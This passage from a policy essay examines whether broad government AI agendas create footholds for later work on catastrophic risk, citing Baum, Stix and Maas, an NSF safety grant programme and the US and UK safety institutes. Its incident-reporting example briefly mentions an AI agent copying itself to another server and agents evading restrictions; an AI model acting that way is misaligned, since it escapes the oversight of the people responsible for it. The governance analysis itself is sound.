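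Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what such actions might be. The paper describes a dispute between "presentists", who want attention on existing AI, and "futurists", who want it on radically more powerful AI. Baum proposed dividing people instead into those who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. Many presentists and futurists would then be on the same side.

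Baum expected policy work on present AI to create "processes and competencies" that would also help with later AI. Legal scholars who write about self-driving cars have to learn how the technology works, and agencies that regulate today's systems need staff who understand them. Baum also favoured permanent institutions and laws written in general terms, because they remain relevant when the technology changes. He acknowledged that companies pay AI experts far more than governments do, but hoped that a strong professional norm of serving society would persuade some experts to take the lower salary.

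Baum thought such norms would last, as norms against slavery and racism have, and that people who cared about the effects of present AI would shift their concern to advanced AI when it arrived. But seven years after Baum's paper, NIST dropped "AI safety" and "responsible AI" from its instructions to research partners. Researchers may still keep a norm that their government has stopped mentioning.

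General laws also have a drawback. Baum borrowed the example of a rule to choose whichever AI design benefits society more. Such a rule never goes out of date, but it leaves companies to decide what counts as a benefit, much as NIST's framework leaves them to decide how much risk to accept.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division between the two camps a mistake. They argued that people focused on the long term have reason to attend to present work, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could strongly affect what happens later. People working on privacy or bias could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who study the more distant future. The claim about policies is close to the foothold argument, but today's policies can affect the long term for better or worse. For example, a government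 that builds its whole testing system around present products may find that system harder to change later.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are themselves a problem. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that a clearer account of how research priorities differ would make agendas more coherent and reveal neglected subjects. For example, AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits neither label, since it may be both imminent and catastrophic.

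Researchers did not reconcile as Baum had hoped. In 2025, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* still found a structural divide between the safety and ethics communities, and proposed shared research programmes and venues to reduce it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of dealing with the tension: confronting each other openly, ignoring each other, coexisting separately, and working together on problems that matter to both, which they call "critical bridging". They favour bridging and found that both communities worry about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance. A government office could make progress on all three without deciding which community is right about extinction.

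### Agreement without shared reasons

Baum wanted the two camps to recognise a common goal. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas asked for less in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Stix had coordinated the EU's expert group on AI. They proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people support the same decision without having to agree on the reasons. They cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent. Countries with very different religions and political philosophies adopted the same list of rights in 1948 without agreeing on why people have them.

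A law that makes companies report AI incidents could work the same way. A consumer group might support it to find hiring tools that reject qualified people, while a researcher who fears loss of control might support it to learn of agents that get around their restrictions. Neither has to persuade the other, and the law gets more votes in the legislature than either could deliver alone.

Problems arise when officials have to choose which reports to investigate. Suppose the reporting office receives 1,000 reports a year and can investigate 100. The consumer group wants it to pick the cases with the most victims, while the researcher wants it to investigate an agent that copied itself to another server and harmed nobody. The law gives officials no basis for choosing, because its supporters never agreed on what the reports were for.

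Stix and Maas warned that such agreements can be brittle and treated them as a stopgap. The supporters back the same policy for different reasons, so new evidence or a smaller budget can divide them. Stix and Maas also warned that an agreement on vague principles may turn out to be the "worst-of-both-worlds".

The European ethics guidelines of 2019 show how that can happen. The expert group called for regular assessments of long-term risks without settling which risks to assess or who should assess them. In the human rights example, countries did nearly the reverse, agreeing on the list and leaving the philosophy open. To keep a foothold, an agenda's supporters need to agree on something concrete, such as a budget or a duty to report, even if they never agree on why they want it.

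### A research programme with two purposes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, ran a programme that is an unusually good test of the argument because people worried about catastrophe helped to fund it. NSF published the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), that February and planned to spend $20 million over two years in partnership with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with it.

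Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the total, and listed it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The forum post *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* reported that the call followed a year of negotiation and that Open Philanthropy's support had been essential. One commenter compared the $20 million with an estimate of $10 million to $50 million for worldwide spending on AI safety in 2020. It was a small amount for the government, since $10 million a year is under 1% of what federal agencies were already spending on unclassified AI research in 2015.

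NSF described the aim as systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence". It wanted them to withstand extreme events, and it sought better ways to monitor them for unusual behaviour. It mentioned medicine, criminal justice, vehicles and finance, but not extinction or loss of control.

NSF's list of "silent failures" included "competently achieving unintended objectives", a phrase that would have stood out to anyone who knew the literature on advanced AI. The agent that kept collecting useless keys had failed in this way. NSF also wanted methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that outside testing would miss. Researchers worried about catastrophe could apply without changing their topic, as could engineers who had never heard of superintelligence.

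NSF excluded proposals that would make systems safer mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. This was a sensible precaution against the kind of safety-washing that Ren and colleagues measured a year later. A commenter on the forum post thought the rule might still admit work that gives a model a better understanding of its own situation, which could make the model more dangerous.

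Every applicant had to state a precise safety property, list the conditions under which it would hold, and test it. This is straightforward for a drone. If its sensors can misjudge its position by up to 10 centimetres and it needs up to 40 centimetres to stop, it will avoid hitting a wall if its software brakes when the measured distance falls to 50 centimetres, provided both limits are correct. Nobody can yet write a comparable rule for "people remain in control of this agent". The requirement encouraged rigorous work, but it favoured researchers whose systems already had exact definitions of safety.

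**The projects.** NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round. Grouped by their main subject, they were:

| Main subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 4 | University of Virginia: rare but realistic situations that make self-driving software fail |
| Learning methods for many kinds of system | 4 | University of Wisconsin: recognising data unlike the training data |
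| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard: checks that keep systems like ChatGPT to their intended behaviour |
| Electric power systems | 1 | Virginia Tech and Berkeley: stress tests for rare events |

Much of this work addresses safe exploration and robustness to changed conditions, two of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. None of the project summaries mentions an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal, although NSF had invited research on this problem. The Harvard project, the only one whose title refers to the long term, comes closest. The other project on generative AI, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, covered both preventing discrimination and aligning systems with human values.

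Open Philanthropy could probably have funded more research on advanced AI through direct grants. It contributed $5 million to a $20 million programme, so the partnership funded more of this research than direct grants would have only if over a quarter of the total went to it. Two of the 11 first-round projects, or 18%, were mainly about generative AI. This count is crude, because a method for monitoring robots may also help to monitor software agents, and the second round may have differed. It also leaves out the experience NSF staff gained in judging research on AI safety. But those are benefits of a foothold, so the grant makes sense mostly if the foothold lasted.

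Open Philanthropy also had little control over the choice of projects. It could observe the review and read anonymous assessments, but NSF made the decisions, and Open Philanthropy's employees could not take part in any proposal. These are proper rules for spending public money, but they meant that Open Philanthropy, the partner motivated by catastrophic risk, could not require projects to address it.

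Others soon described the programme as ordinary engineering. *Algorithmic Robustness*, a November 2023 report, listed it beside NSF's programmes on cybersecurity and on machines that combine software with physical parts. Potomac Officers Club, citing Federal News Network, reported that the NSF official Michael Littman explained the idea as an algorithm that "will hopefully learn to be better, rather than degrade" as it receives more data. The abstract of another funded project, posted by CPS-VO, repeats the complaint about fixed test sets from NSF's call almost word for word.

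In February 2025, the grant recipients met other researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls the safety of robots and control systems the "catalyst" for the programme. Most recipients had backgrounds in control theory, formal methods (mathematical ways of checking software) or related engineering. The report lists Open Philanthropy as a partner but does not mention that organisation's concern about advanced AI.

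The participants listed "avoiding catastrophic failures" as one meaning of safety, but their examples were smaller in scale. They compared a robot that spills water in a laboratory with one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance, and one bad driver with a fleet of badly programmed cars.

There were also signs of the later turn that the foothold argument predicts. The organisers invited specialists in language models, and one working group discussed attacks on AI agents. The report argues that government should pay for safety research because companies find it hard to profit from safety, and it calls for a new research programme on safety.

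NSF has since archived the original one. It had planned only two rounds, so the closure does not mean that officials turned against the subject. Some grants appear to be still running. GrantEngine, a website that copies federal award notices, lists a project on small self-driving cars with an end date of July 2027. The partnership produced several years of research and a group of trained people, but no permanent budget or office. The broad language won agreement, as expected under this view, though it took a year of negotiation and $5 million of private money.

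### Where the capacity came from

Governments now have more capacity to deal with catastrophic risk than they had in 2016, but this may be because AI became much more capable and military and intelligence agencies took an interest, rather than because of broad agendas.

According to the foothold argument, officials act when new evidence arrives, so better AI is not really a competing explanation. The test is whether a foothold helped them act sooner or do more. The EU and the United States can be roughly compared, because ChatGPT appeared in both at the same time. European legislators could add duties on loss of control to a bill already before them. The United States had only NIST's voluntary framework, which would not have obliged companies to do anything even if it had included a long chapter on catastrophe.

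The comparison suggests that legal authority explains the different outcomes, and that broad language would have achieved little without it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the EU is also more inclined to regulate technology. The European foothold was also a bill rather than an office, and it took outside advocates to use it.

Britain's AI Safety Institute fits the argument less well, because officials spoke openly of catastrophe when they founded it. They did not gradually turn an existing office for trustworthy AI to extreme risks, and they later cut some of the institute's broader duties.

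The US AI Safety Institute partly supports this view. The government placed it in NIST, which already worked on AI standards and risk, and this is the kind of foothold the view describes. But the institute probably survived in 2025 more because of its work on national security than because of its place in NIST.

National security policy can also give governments the capacity to act on AI without a trustworthy AI agenda. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. This fits the foothold argument in that officials applied an existing power to a new danger, but the power came from trade and defence law. Anyone who credits broad AI agendas with the intervention would have to show that officials needed them to recognise the danger.

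### How a foothold can be lost

The US centre shows how much a government can weaken an office without abolishing it. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described it as "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department.

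Closeness to the White House could give the centre more influence, just as Jade Leung's second post, as the Prime Minister's adviser, may have done for the British institute. But the American arrangement is informal, and without published research outsiders cannot tell whether political staff have changed or suppressed a finding. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House also disclosed neither the voluntary testing framework it completed in August nor the measures it would use.

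The centre still does some work on severe risks. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre. So the centre has kept some usable expertise through two changes of name and a change of president, though a private company published the test.

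A Conservative government founded Britain's institute, and the Labour government elected in 2024 kept it, renamed it and later increased its budget. A foothold in government can therefore survive a change of party. Britain's institute may have fared better than America's because British parties disagreed less about AI. Another possible reason is that the British institute always put extreme risks first, whereas the American one's wider mandate made it easier for Republicans to associate "AI safety" with left-wing social policy.

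If the second reason is right, the breadth that makes an agenda easy to approve can also make it easy to attack. Narrow agendas meet opposition too, so advocates can't avoid it by choosing a different label, though their choice can affect who opposes them. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that presenting safety as a matter of extinction may lead people who reject those predictions to resist safety measures, and may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons.

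An office may also survive but lose its purpose. Someone who joins an agency to work on catastrophic risk has to meet its targets, please its managers and answer this year's questions, which may be about hiring software. After a few years, that person may be an expert on hiring software. The NSF programme changed in a similar way. Most of the money it received from a funder worried about advanced AI went to research on making machines reliable. The researchers had not abandoned an earlier concern, because most were engineers who had always worked on robots and control systems, and the programme paid them to continue.

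The leaders of the British institute still recognise the larger danger. Its directors sent a warning to the Prime Minister in November 2026, which is what supporters of a foothold in government hope insiders will do. The directors had the expertise to recognise the problem, and the Prime Minister had the power to respond. But the directors had no power of their own over companies. The EU's AI Office has that power but few staff to use it.
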